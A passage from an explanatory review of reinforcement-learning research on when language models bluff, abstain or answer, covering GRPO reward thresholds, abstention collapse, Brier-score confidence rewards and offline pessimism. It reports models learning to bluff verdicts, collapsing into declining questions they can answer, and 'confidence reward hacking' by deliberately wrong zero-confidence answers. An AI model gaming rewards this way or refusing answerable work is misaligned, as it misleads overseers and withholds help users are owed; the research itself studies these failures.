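The attempt earns pr on average, so it beats the bluff when pr is greater than b. The same comparison determines which one GRPO reinforces. In a group of eight with three bluffs and five attempts, the expected average reward is (3b + 5pr)/8. Relative to that average, each bluff earns 5(b − pr)/8 and each attempt earns 3(pr − b)/8 on average. Changing the mix of bluffs and attempts changes the size of these differences but not their signs. This holds for the version of GRPO that Bottman and Oblomkov used, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

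The main experiments used logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earned a reward b of 0.6, even without a proof. Answering "underivable" earned r, but only with a correct list of everything that does follow. The starting model's lists were correct with probability p, which was 77%. When r was set so that pr/b was 0.80, the model soon called every goal derivable. When the ratio was 1.07, the model still gave the honest verdict on about 95% of the underivable goals after 100 training steps. Across seven combinations of model and task, every run with a ratio above 1 ended with more than 20% honest verdicts.

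### How improving can rescue a run

Some runs with a ratio below 1 also ended with mostly honest verdicts. At a ratio of 0.95, the model began to bluff more in all four runs, and the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering to between 68% and 85%. Over the same period, the share of correct lists rose from 77% to about 87%. With r = 0.737, this raised the value of an attempt from 0.57, less than the 0.6 for bluffing, to about 0.64. Honest verdicts recovered because the model improved while it was still attempting some lists.

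To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control, called the lottery, that gave the honest verdict a reward of r with 77% probability, whether or not the list was correct. The average reward was the same at the start as in the checked runs, but improving no longer increased it. All four lottery runs at 0.95 ended with at most 1% honest verdicts. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs ended mostly honest and none of the lottery runs did. This is unusually good evidence about cause, because the two rewards differ only in whether skill affects them.

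The rescue works only close to the threshold. On the easier puzzles, every run at 0.80 collapsed, and one of two survived at 0.93. A designer can widen the margin by starting with a high r and lowering it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, three runs trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs trained at the same final r without the higher start ended between 20% and 47%.

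### When the honest verdict earns too much

The highest possible r is not necessarily best, because the model also trains on correct programs, and training on one program changes its verdicts on others. Early in training, the correct programs pull the model toward answering "correct" for every program. At a ratio of 1.25, this effect was strong enough that a Qwen coding model went from catching 66% of the bugs to catching none, though it had recovered to 39% by the end of training. The effect weakens once the model gives the same verdict in every response to a correct program, since a group of responses with identical rewards produces no update.

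A high r causes the opposite problem, because training the model to answer "buggy" also makes it more likely to call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly updates on one kind of program affect the other, and predicted that this would become a problem when r exceeds about 2.2. At an r of 2, two coding models still called 79% and 78% of the correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At 3, those figures fell to 45% and 52%. Each figure comes from one run, and the upper limit on r appeared only on code. When the researchers removed correct programs from the training data, the model caught every bug but also called every correct program buggy.

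### Four penalties on school maths

In a third task, the sure payment went to "I don't know", so the model could collapse into abstaining instead of bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the model's starting accuracy of 70.1%, the break-even penalty is about 2.34. They tried two penalties below this critical value and two above it:

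| Penalty for a wrong answer | Multiple of the critical penalty | Success rate at which answering breaks even | Abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, answering initially lost points on average, but the model kept answering. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75%, and answering began to gain points on average. The model probably got better at solving problems rather than just abstaining on the hard ones, because accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with the smallest penalty, where it hardly ever abstained. The recovery looks like the one in the logic puzzles, but the cause is unconfirmed because the maths experiments didn't include a lottery run.

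At a penalty of 9.38, the model needed 90% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining. It reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. By the end it abstained even on every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Some of these problems must have had success rates well above 90%, although eight successes don't guarantee that, since a problem with a rate of exactly 90% would be solved in all eight attempts 43% of the time. On a problem that the model solves 98% of the time, answering would have earned 0.79 points on average, while abstaining earned 0.

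An agent that applied Chow's rule to each problem would have kept answering the easy ones. This model behaved more as if it had compared its average success rate with a single threshold. A likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same reply to every problem, so an update that raises its probability on a hard problem also raises it on an easy one. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover for the puzzles and the programs but not for maths. They also did not test any penalties between 2.93 and 9.38, where the model might have abstained on only some of the problems.

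### Payoffs or uncertainty?

Payoffs clearly affect abstention in all of this work, and there is some evidence that models also respond to their chances of answering a particular question correctly. At the penalty of 2.93, the maths model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. It still answered nearly nine in ten of the problems it was worst at. Jha and colleagues' Qwen model appears to have been more selective.

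Neither result shows that models respond to epistemic uncertainty. These rewards all depend on whether answers are right, or on a label, not on how sure the model is. A model might give the same wrong answer eight times to one question and eight different wrong answers to another. Only the second pattern looks like uncertainty, but TruthRL and TIAR encourage abstention equally on both. A designer should want this, since a confident error is no better than a hesitant one. But it also means a model could learn to abstain based on features that go with failure, such as a question's topic, without estimating how much it knows.

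A model that rarely abstains may still be able to tell when it should. Liang and colleagues gave their untrained 3-billion-parameter model five worked examples in the prompt, one of which ended in "I don't know". Its abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, while needless abstention rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%.

Bottman and Oblomkov similarly found that models whose reward had taught them to bluff still contained the information needed for an honest verdict. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal signals to separate derivable goals from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that called almost everything derivable after training. Given one goal of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

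## Why can a penalty for errors end in an agent that declines everything?

At the harshest penalty that Bottman and Oblomkov tried, their maths model stopped answering even the problems it had reliably solved before training. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how such a collapse can happen, though they don't discuss those runs.

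If the training reward is exactly the score the designer wants, with 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then the proxy and true rewards are identical. An agent that abstains too much under this reward has failed to learn a better policy that the same reward would favor, so it is not reward hacking.

### Why the anchor doesn't hold

In their analysis, the agent answers a question with probability

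σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−v),

where v is a number that training adjusts. At v = 2 the agent answers 88% of the time, and at v = −5 less than 1% of the time. If its answer is right with probability q, answering earns m = (1 + L)q − L on average, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training moves v in proportion to the slope of that expected reward, which is

σ′(v) × m, with σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is close to the probability of answering when answers are rare. An agent that answers one time in a thousand has a factor of about 0.001, because it almost never samples an answer it could learn from.

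The KL anchor should pull the agent back toward its starting behaviour, but the slope of its penalty contains the same factor. With v₀ for the starting value and β for the strength of the anchor, the full update is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

As the agent stops answering, the reward's push and the anchor's pull both shrink toward zero. The shared factor shrinks both equally, so the bracket determines which is stronger. In the bracket, the anchor's pull grows only in proportion to the change in v, while the answer probability falls exponentially. If L = 4.5 and q = 0.2, then m = −3.4. With β = 0.01, the two forces balance only when v has fallen by 340, and by then the agent would effectively never answer.

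The KL penalty only weakly discourages total abstention. For an agent that starts out answering 88% of the time, the divergence at total abstention is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.02 points, compared with 4.5 points for a single wrong answer. Che and colleagues fitted a version of their model to public benchmark scores and found that, at the same starting rate, always abstaining scores higher than the starting policy for any β below 0.116, even after subtracting the KL penalty. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

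Two other ways of keeping the agent close to its starting model would better prevent total abstention, though standard human feedback training uses neither. A penalty on the distance between the old and new parameters lacks the vanishing factor, and the answer rate stops falling at a level roughly proportional to β log(1/β). A penalty on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the current one, becomes infinite at total abstention, so the agent keeps answering some questions.

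### Three conditions for collapse

The agent collapses only if answering everything loses points on average, which happens when its average accuracy is below the abstention threshold. In one simulation, half of the questions had q = 0.9 and half had q = 0.2, for an average of 0.55. The agent collapsed at L = 4.5, where the threshold is 0.82, but not at L = 1, where it is 0.5.

The questions must also share a *bounded readout*. In the analysis, the agent computes v for every question as c₀ + c₁φ, where φ is an internal confidence signal between 0 and 1, and c₀ and c₁ are the same for all questions. Suppose that 80% of questions have q = 0.2 and 20% have q = 0.95. At L = 4.5, answering loses 3.4 points on each hard question and gains 0.7 on each easy one, for an average loss of about 2.6. Training therefore lowers c₀, which makes the agent less likely to answer the easy questions too. Training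 could protect the easy questions by changing c₁, but because φ stays between 0 and 1, v can differ between two questions by at most the size of c₁, which grows only with the logarithm of training time.

If every question had its own v, training would approach Chow's rule, with errors only for questions very near the threshold. If the confidence signal were unbounded, the agent could separate easy from hard questions much sooner. In the simulations, an agent with an unbounded signal went silent but had recovered the best possible score by time 10,000. An agent with a weak bounded signal was still silent at time 10 million. (Time here is the idealised time of the equations, not a count of training steps.)

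Finally, an agent can learn to decline everything only if abstention is an action it chooses during training. An agent that must answer every question and only reports its confidence can't learn to stop answering, and its update doesn't contain the vanishing factor. The remedy below relies on this.

Che and colleagues prove that removing any one of these conditions prevents a lasting collapse, but only for the simple kind of agent they analyse. Their theorems do not cover language models, which use the same network to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

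### Why the reward curve looks healthy

A simplified calculation shows what the training log would look like. Suppose the answer probability P is already small and each answer loses k points on average. The mean reward is then −kP. Training lowers v at a rate of kP, which lowers P at a rate of kP². Solving this equation gives

P = 1 / (1/P₀ + kt),

where P₀ is the starting probability and t is training time. With k = 2 and P₀ = 0.1:

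| Time | Share of questions answered | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 3.3% | −0.067 |
| 100 | 0.48% | −0.0095 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | −0.0010 |

The mean reward approaches −1/t, whatever the value of k. It rises steadily toward zero, which is the score of an agent that answers nothing. This is better than the losses of the starting policy, but the agent could have scored above zero by answering the easy questions. A plot of the reward alone shows only the improvement. Plotting coverage next to it would expose the problem, especially coverage on questions the model is known to be able to answer.

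The full proof, for questions that share a readout, bounds the size of the negative reward during the decline between constant multiples of 1/t and 1/(t log² t). It also shows that the silence is temporary, because the few remaining answers slowly concentrate on easier questions until answering is worthwhile again. In one simulation, the mean reward rose above zero at a time of about 11,500. An agent that always took the more probable of its two options stayed silent until a time between 30,000 and 50,000.

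Getting better at the task could also lead the agent to answer again, since the first condition fails once average accuracy passes the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model apparently escaped this way at a penalty of 2.93. But an agent that seldom answers gets little practice. In a simulation where Che and colleagues let accuracy improve, it rose by only 0.005 during the collapse, far short of the 0.27 the agent needed. A penalty slightly too harsh for the starting model may therefore do no lasting harm, but a much harsher one can keep the agent from learning enough to make answering worthwhile.

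### How GRPO replaces the penalty

The calculation above leaves out standard GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which changes the penalty the agent learns from. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one. Dividing by the spread then cancels the size of that answer's reward, as it does for a lone abstention among wrong answers. In a group of eight, a single answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100.

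The average update therefore favours answering whenever q is above 0.5, as if L were 1. With a designed penalty of 4.5, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Answering a question with q = 0.7 loses 0.65 points on average, so the agent should abstain, but GRPO makes answering more likely once answers are rare. When answers are common, the updates follow the designed threshold and make answering less likely. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the agent abstains on questions between the two thresholds. For questions with q below 0.5, both effects make answering less likely, and the division speeds up the early part of the fall in answering.

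The designer's reward is correct here too. If anything is misspecified, it is the reward that the algorithm substitutes for it.

Some training programs discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. If the agent answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the program has to sample about 125 times as many responses for each update. Che and colleagues prove that this filtering doesn't change the average push from the reward per sampled response. But the program applies the anchor only once per update, so filtering weakens the anchor relative to the reward.

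The same difficulty limits how well changing the reward can correct an agent that declines almost everything. The thermostat of Zhang and colleagues penalizes abstaining when the agent does it too often, but a group of sampled responses can push the agent back toward answering only if at least one of them is an answer. If the agent answers one time in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 contains an answer. This kind of correction probably has to act before answering becomes rare.

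Che and colleagues used a small gate with four adjustable numbers to test the effect of dividing by the spread. The gate's input was a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose answers they had graded in advance. When answers were rare, the update was the same at different penalties, as predicted. When the group size fell from 256 to 64, the answer rate at which the behaviour changed moved by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4. Their experiments on whole language models used a method that doesn't divide by the spread, so the evidence for an effective penalty of 1 comes from exact calculation and this small gate.

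### Silence on questions the model can answer

For the main experiments, the researchers trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA. To meet the first condition, they made 80% of the mixture questions that the model answered correctly only 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% questions that it answered correctly at least 90% of the time. The penalty put the threshold at 0.82. The model began each response with a symbol for either answering or abstaining, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

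The table tracks the median probability that the model would answer a question, across 500 questions kept out of training. All 500 came from the group the model usually got right.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty (three seeds) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | at most 0.00002 at step 8,000 |
| 1.5B, control (three seeds) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty (one seed) | 0.555 | near 0.0001 | 1.0 at the end |
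| 7B, control (one seed) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The smaller model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at each check, and in every run, even a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy stayed above the threshold for at least 432 of the 500 questions.

The control removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty and the same random draws. The model still answered the easy questions in all three seeds. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had caused the model to decline the easy ones. It doesn't show that the readout has to be bounded, or that a different anchor would have prevented the collapse. The evidence for those claims comes from the mathematics and the simulations.

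As predicted, both gradients had vanished by the end of the penalty runs. The reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero, compared with 108 in the matching control run, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model stopped answering within only ten steps, so the slow 1/t law better describes the long tail than how quickly a real model stops answering.

The 7B model was already cautious. When given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. It still collapsed within ten steps, abstained for about 6,000 steps, and recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer. At step 5,000, the collapse would have looked permanent. A single run can't show whether recovery is typical at this size.

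The usual explanations of abstention don't fit this case. The easy questions had a high expected value, the model had ample evidence about them, and the reward for abstaining was zero. An agent that abstains despite good data and a correct reward may therefore be able to do the task, and the simplest way to find out is to force it to act.

### Similar behaviour in logic puzzles

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) had already reported something similar in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. They used the same form of reward, with penalties from 0 to 20, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

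With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model learned to abstain selectively. It declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and it was wrong less than 2% of the time. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

The model trained with an error penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle and earned nothing, even though a better policy existed. Mohamadi and colleagues had trained another model from the same starting point on the same puzzles, but with a penalty of 10. When they scored that model using a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle.

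They interpret the temporary jump at a penalty of 10 as a sign that the model was learning when to abstain. The jump also resembles the silence and late recovery that Che and colleagues describe. A model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right, which is below the thresholds of 0.91 and 0.95 for penalties of 10 and 20, so answering everything would have lost points. But this connection is an inference, and the model had another reason to abstain in the puzzle runs. A badly formatted or overlong response lost half the penalty, so attempting a long solution carried an additional risk.

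An agent that loses points on average doesn't always end up declining everything. On competition maths problems, a larger Qwen model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems and got 96% of the rest right. Without a penalty, it had been right 88.6% of the time, slightly below the threshold of 91%. The model had evidently learned to tell well enough which problems it was likely to get right. It may also have declined everything for a while and then recovered, since the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best validation reward.

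### Answer everything, then apply the threshold

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only in use does the system withhold answers whose reported confidence is below the threshold.

The squared term is a *Brier score*, which forecasters have long used to judge stated probabilities. Its average is best when c equals the true probability q, and the slope of that average is 2(q − c). This slope has no factor that vanishes as confidence falls, so a report that is too low gets a strong push upward. That push is the part of the score that matters, because when the researchers made the score flat below the threshold, the learned confidence slid down to the threshold and got stuck there.

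In the simulations at L = 4.5, the results were one-sided:

| Quality of the confidence signal | Best possible coverage | Abstention as an action | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

The most similar earlier method is from Damani and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL anchor, using a reward for correctness minus the squared error of its stated confidence. The model read several paragraphs and answered a question that required combining them, but the researchers had removed some that it needed. On the standard version of this test, it was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% after training for correctness alone. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

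Most of the improvement came from the reward, because prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. On six other kinds of test, the gap after confidence training was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's 0.46. That is still too large for a system that withholds answers at a precise threshold.

### Why confidence alone isn't enough

A reward for accurate confidence can teach a model to abstain. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can say "I don't know", report a confidence of zero and get a perfect score on every question. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and report that it occurs in training on practical datasets. A model can also get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero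 confidence.

The table compares rewards for a question the model would get right 40% of the time. Each reward omits constants so that a deliberate miss with zero confidence scores 0.

| Reward | Average for an honest attempt | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | deliberate miss |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | −0.27 | deliberate miss |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | deliberate miss |
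| Correctness plus the Brier score (Damani and colleagues) | 0.16 | honest attempt |
| Twice correctness plus the Brier score (Che and colleagues) | 0.56 | honest attempt |

Tan and colleagues prove that a combination of correctness and the Brier score is safe only if the Brier score has at most the same weight as correctness. Che and colleagues want it to have strictly less. The two results are compatible. With equal weights, a model that has probability q of being correct and reports its confidence honestly earns q² on average, so trying always earns more than failing on purpose. But raising q from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 points, compared with about 0.01 when correctness has double weight. Equal weights are enough to make the honest policy the best one, while extra weight on correctness gives a poor model more reward for its first improvements.

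### How well the remedy worked

With double weight on correctness, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05. Unlike the runs with abstention as an action, none of these ended with the model declining everything.

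The evidence that the models abstain on the right questions is much weaker. At 69% accuracy, reporting 69% confidence for every answer would give an average squared error of 0.21, slightly better than the trained 1.5B model. At 94% accuracy, reporting 94% every time would give 0.055, about the same as the 7B model. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, most of the improvement came from getting more answers right, not from telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers identify the confidence readout as the bottleneck. They used a simple linear function of the model's internal state after it read the question, and did not test confidence stated in words.

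Direct training can also do better when it doesn't collapse. On the competition maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained with an error penalty to a model trained to state its confidence, following Damani and colleagues. They applied the appropriate threshold to the stated confidence to decide when that model abstained. The two approaches scored equally when errors weren't penalised, but the penalty-trained models scored higher whenever they were, especially when the penalty was large. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to abstain can also learn when a long solution isn't worth pursuing, which it can't learn from a confidence score added to a finished answer. Training a model to report confidence therefore seems safer against collapse, but it doesn't always give better results.

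### How far the result extends

The collapse experiments used two sizes of one model family, on short factual questions, with mixtures the researchers built to meet their conditions. The model also had to choose between answering and abstaining at its first symbol. Che and colleagues did not test a model that reasons at length before it writes "I don't know", as one may in ordinary use. Their analysis also does not cover several common features of training programs, such as limits on the size of each update.

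Results on AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, suggest that the problem could be widespread. When the benchmark launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. A negative score means that a model was wrong more often than right on the questions it attempted. If such a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, training on these questions would at first push it toward declining to answer. But models also decline questions for other reasons, and developers don't have to train on questions as hard as those in a benchmark.

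TruthRL and TIAR penalised errors without causing runaway abstention, which seems to contradict the theory. Che and colleagues reply that both used a penalty of 1, so GRPO's substitution changes nothing, and that their training questions were probably easy enough for answering to earn more than abstaining on average. They add that where it didn't, a rising reward would not rule out a collapse. The low penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the competition maths model of Mohamadi and colleagues kept answering at a penalty of 10. The claim about easy questions is simple to check, because the first condition never held if the TruthRL and TIAR models started out right on more than half of their training questions.

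## Does caution under uncertainty protect against a wrong reward?

Caution protects against a wrong reward only if the agent is uncertain in the situations where the reward is wrong. It often isn't, because a reward function can consistently give high reward to the wrong behaviour.

An agent can be uncertain about how much proxy reward an action will bring, and also about whether the proxy measures what the designer wants. Every attempt gives the agent another example of the proxy reward, so practice resolves the first uncertainty. The second remains however much the agent practices, because it never sees the true reward.

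### An exploit that every model agrees on

Suppose a warehouse robot earns proxy reward for every scan. The designer wants it to sort parcels, but it can also scan the same parcel repeatedly or call a person for a guaranteed reward of 5. Five networks estimate the value of each option, and the robot uses the lowest of these estimates, a simple form of pessimism.

| Option | Five estimates | Average | Lowest | True reward |
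|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescan, after a few tries | 2, 5, 9, 10, 14 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rescan, after thousands of tries | 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1, 12.2 | 12 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Sort the parcels, after a few tries | 4, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Call a person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After a few tries, a greedy robot would rescan, because 8 is the highest average. The cautious robot calls a person, so at this stage its caution does protect the designer. Suppose that random exploration, or a log from an older robot, then supplies thousands of rescans. The networks converge on about 12, and even the lowest estimate is far above 5, so the cautious robot now rescans too. Training it against the worst predictions, as in the k-of-N method, would make no difference, because the worst prediction is also high. The networks' predictions are correct, since rescanning does bring 12 points of proxy reward.

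Caution also steers the robot away from sorting, which it has hardly practised. If someone blocked the rescanning, the robot would call a person instead of sorting, because its lowest estimate for sorting is 4. An agent like this favours the actions it has practised most, whether or not the designer wants them.

The example suggests that caution should help most when the agent has had no chance to practise the exploit. This can happen in offline learning if the exploit is missing from the training data.

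### Treating the unknown as a dead end

*MOReL* (2020) is an offline method that builds this kind of caution into a simulated world. It uses the record to learn a model of how actions change the state, and divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the model, every unknown pair leads to a state named HALT, which has a low reward and no exit. The agent then looks for the best policy inside the model.

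According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), *MOReL* uses several networks to predict the next state and treats an action as unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. Say the threshold is 2 cm and three networks predict that a robot arm will end up at 10, 10.5 and 11 cm. The largest distance is 1 cm, so the action is known. If they predict 3, 10 and 18 cm, the largest distance is 15 cm, so the action leads to HALT.

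HALT is a penalty that exists only in the model, so the agent can't choose it as a way to abstain in the real world. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) points out that the best policy in the model tries to avoid actions with a high model error. The finished agent therefore keeps doing familiar things when it is uncertain, rather than stopping. This amounts to abstention only if the familiar things include doing nothing.

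This works only if the reward for HALT is low enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the run with a reward of zero. That deters the agent from the unknown if known actions earn positive rewards. But suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and its known route takes 30 steps. Ignoring discounting, the known route is worth −30 and the unknown is worth 0, so the best plan in the model is to enter the unknown and end the run.

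*MOReL*'s disagreement measure also doesn't test whether the reward is right. The networks predict movements, so their predictions can match exactly even for an action that the proxy rewards too highly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the published *MOReL* code uses a hand-written reward function, although the *MOReL* paper describes learning it. The code also lacks the HALT state and uses a very different penalty from the one in the paper, so its scores don't reliably show how well the paper's design works.

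### Good behaviour from useless rewards

Avoiding the unknown can still make up for a wrong reward, and sometimes for the lack of any useful reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took standard datasets of simulated robot behavior and replaced the rewards with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. Some agents with wrong rewards did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

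In one task, a one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained with an algorithm called ATAC often learned to hop well from all three substitute rewards, and they stayed upright longer than a policy that copied the recorded actions. This is especially surprising for the reversed reward, which penalises the robot for doing what it should.

For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the lowest possible value is −100. A pessimistic agent assigns this value to anything the data doesn't cover. In the data, some robots walk indefinitely and earn a true reward of 0.9 per step. Others earn the same reward per step until they fall after 10 steps, when their recordings end.

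| Reward in training | Value of walking on | Value of falling after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −90 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 50 | −86 |
| Reversed | −90 | −99 |

The agent prefers to keep walking in every row, even under the reversed reward, where it loses 0.9 points per step. An agent without pessimism would value everything after a fall at 0. Under the reversed reward, falling would then be worth about −9 and walking −90, so that agent would fall as soon as possible. The random reward is a weaker test on this kind of task because it gives an average of 0.5 per step for staying upright, so even an agent without pessimism would have a reason to keep walking.

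Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic offline agent approximately solves the problem of maximising the proxy reward while staying within the situations and actions that the record covers. This constraint applies to the whole future, so copying recorded actions isn't enough to satisfy it. An action can be common in the record and still lead, several steps later, to a situation the record doesn't cover.

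In a small grid puzzle, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. The recorded runs that touched lava ended early. An offline method called PEVI lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears in the record. It also gives the lowest value to runs that end early. PEVI learned the same successful policy from all three substitute rewards, while the agent that copied the record failed.

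### What the record has to contain

Staying within the record helps only if the policies that do so are good ones. Li and colleagues call this condition *positive data bias*. To measure it, one takes the policies that stay within the record and nearly maximise the wrong reward, and finds how far the worst of them falls short of the best possible true reward. A smaller shortfall means a stronger bias, and so a record that better compensates for the wrong reward. The agent can therefore do well if the reward is correct or the record has a strong positive bias.

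The bias can arise without anyone intending it. Engineers stop recording when a robot falls, and they let doctors or qualified drivers make the decisions in dangerous settings. The data then contain long stretches of acceptable behaviour and only short stretches of unacceptable behaviour. By choosing what to record and when to stop, people add information to the data that the reward lacks.

The results varied with the record much as the theory predicts:

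| Record | Does staying within it favour good behaviour? | Agents with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and walker, one recorded policy of modest skill | Yes, because good runs last longer | ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally did well |
| Expert runs | Yes, because nearly all the behaviour is good | Expert-level results for many combinations of task and algorithm |
| Hopper and walker, a mixture of policies | Less, because there are many ways to stay upright | Generally worse than with the true reward |
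| A running robot, every run 1,000 steps long | Not through length | Usually no better than copying the record |
| Robot-arm tasks with a goal | Yes, because failed runs time out and successes count as lasting for ever | ATAC and PSPI usually matched or beat copying |

The most useful comparison is the running robot, whose runs don't end if it falls. All the runs in one of its datasets were the same length, but their scores ranged from 0 to nearly 100. Surviving therefore didn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and performance fell as the training reward moved further from the true one.

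The robot-arm tasks are a harder test of the theory than the hopper. Li and colleagues used 15 tasks from Meta-World, with 110 recorded runs for each, and tested on 50 new goals. The random reward pays for every step, so a failed run of 500 steps earns more than a quick success. ATAC and PSPI still beat copying by a clear margin on several tasks, including pushing an object and inserting a peg. However, copying often beat offline learning even when offline learning had the true reward.

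The algorithm also mattered. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. CQL, a popular method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, usually failed on the walker when the reward was wrong. The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward, possibly because it imitates runs with a chosen score and doesn't explicitly maximise anything. Its results are therefore weak evidence about pessimism.

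Li and colleagues learned only after submitting their paper that another group had already noticed similar behaviour. The main finding is well supported on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks use simulated robots and records that researchers prepared.

### When survival means doing nothing

Suppose the walking robot's record also contains robots that stand still. They never fall, and their true reward is 0 per step. Under the reversed reward, standing still is worth 0, walking −90 and falling −99, so the pessimistic agent now stands still. Pessimism stops it from falling, but the wrong reward determines whether it survives by walking or by standing still.

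Li and colleagues warn that a record's bias may also run against what the user wants, in which case even a correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. As an invented example, suppose robots that attempted a repair often broke down, which ended their records, while idle robots ran all day. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would learn from this record to be idle, even if the reward for a successful repair were large. It would be abstaining because of uncertainty that came from how the engineers stopped recording.

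A more varied record gives the agent better behaviour to choose from when the reward is correct, but a wrong reward can turn that variety into more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the data. The warehouse robot's log of thousands of rescans is an extreme case, because rescanning lies well within the record and pessimism gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

If the designer can recognise unacceptable behaviour, they can remove it from the training data. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from a benchmark's recorded data, then trained ATAC and PSPI as usual. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safety method for each task and mostly kept safety costs low. The exceptions were tasks that involved driving in circles, on which other methods also struggled. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

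Li and colleagues also suggest training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, as a control that could help explain why an agent abstains. The aim is to separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the record and the pessimism. If an agent trained on zero rewards abstains as often as the original, then a reward for inaction isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

### Making the reward uncertain

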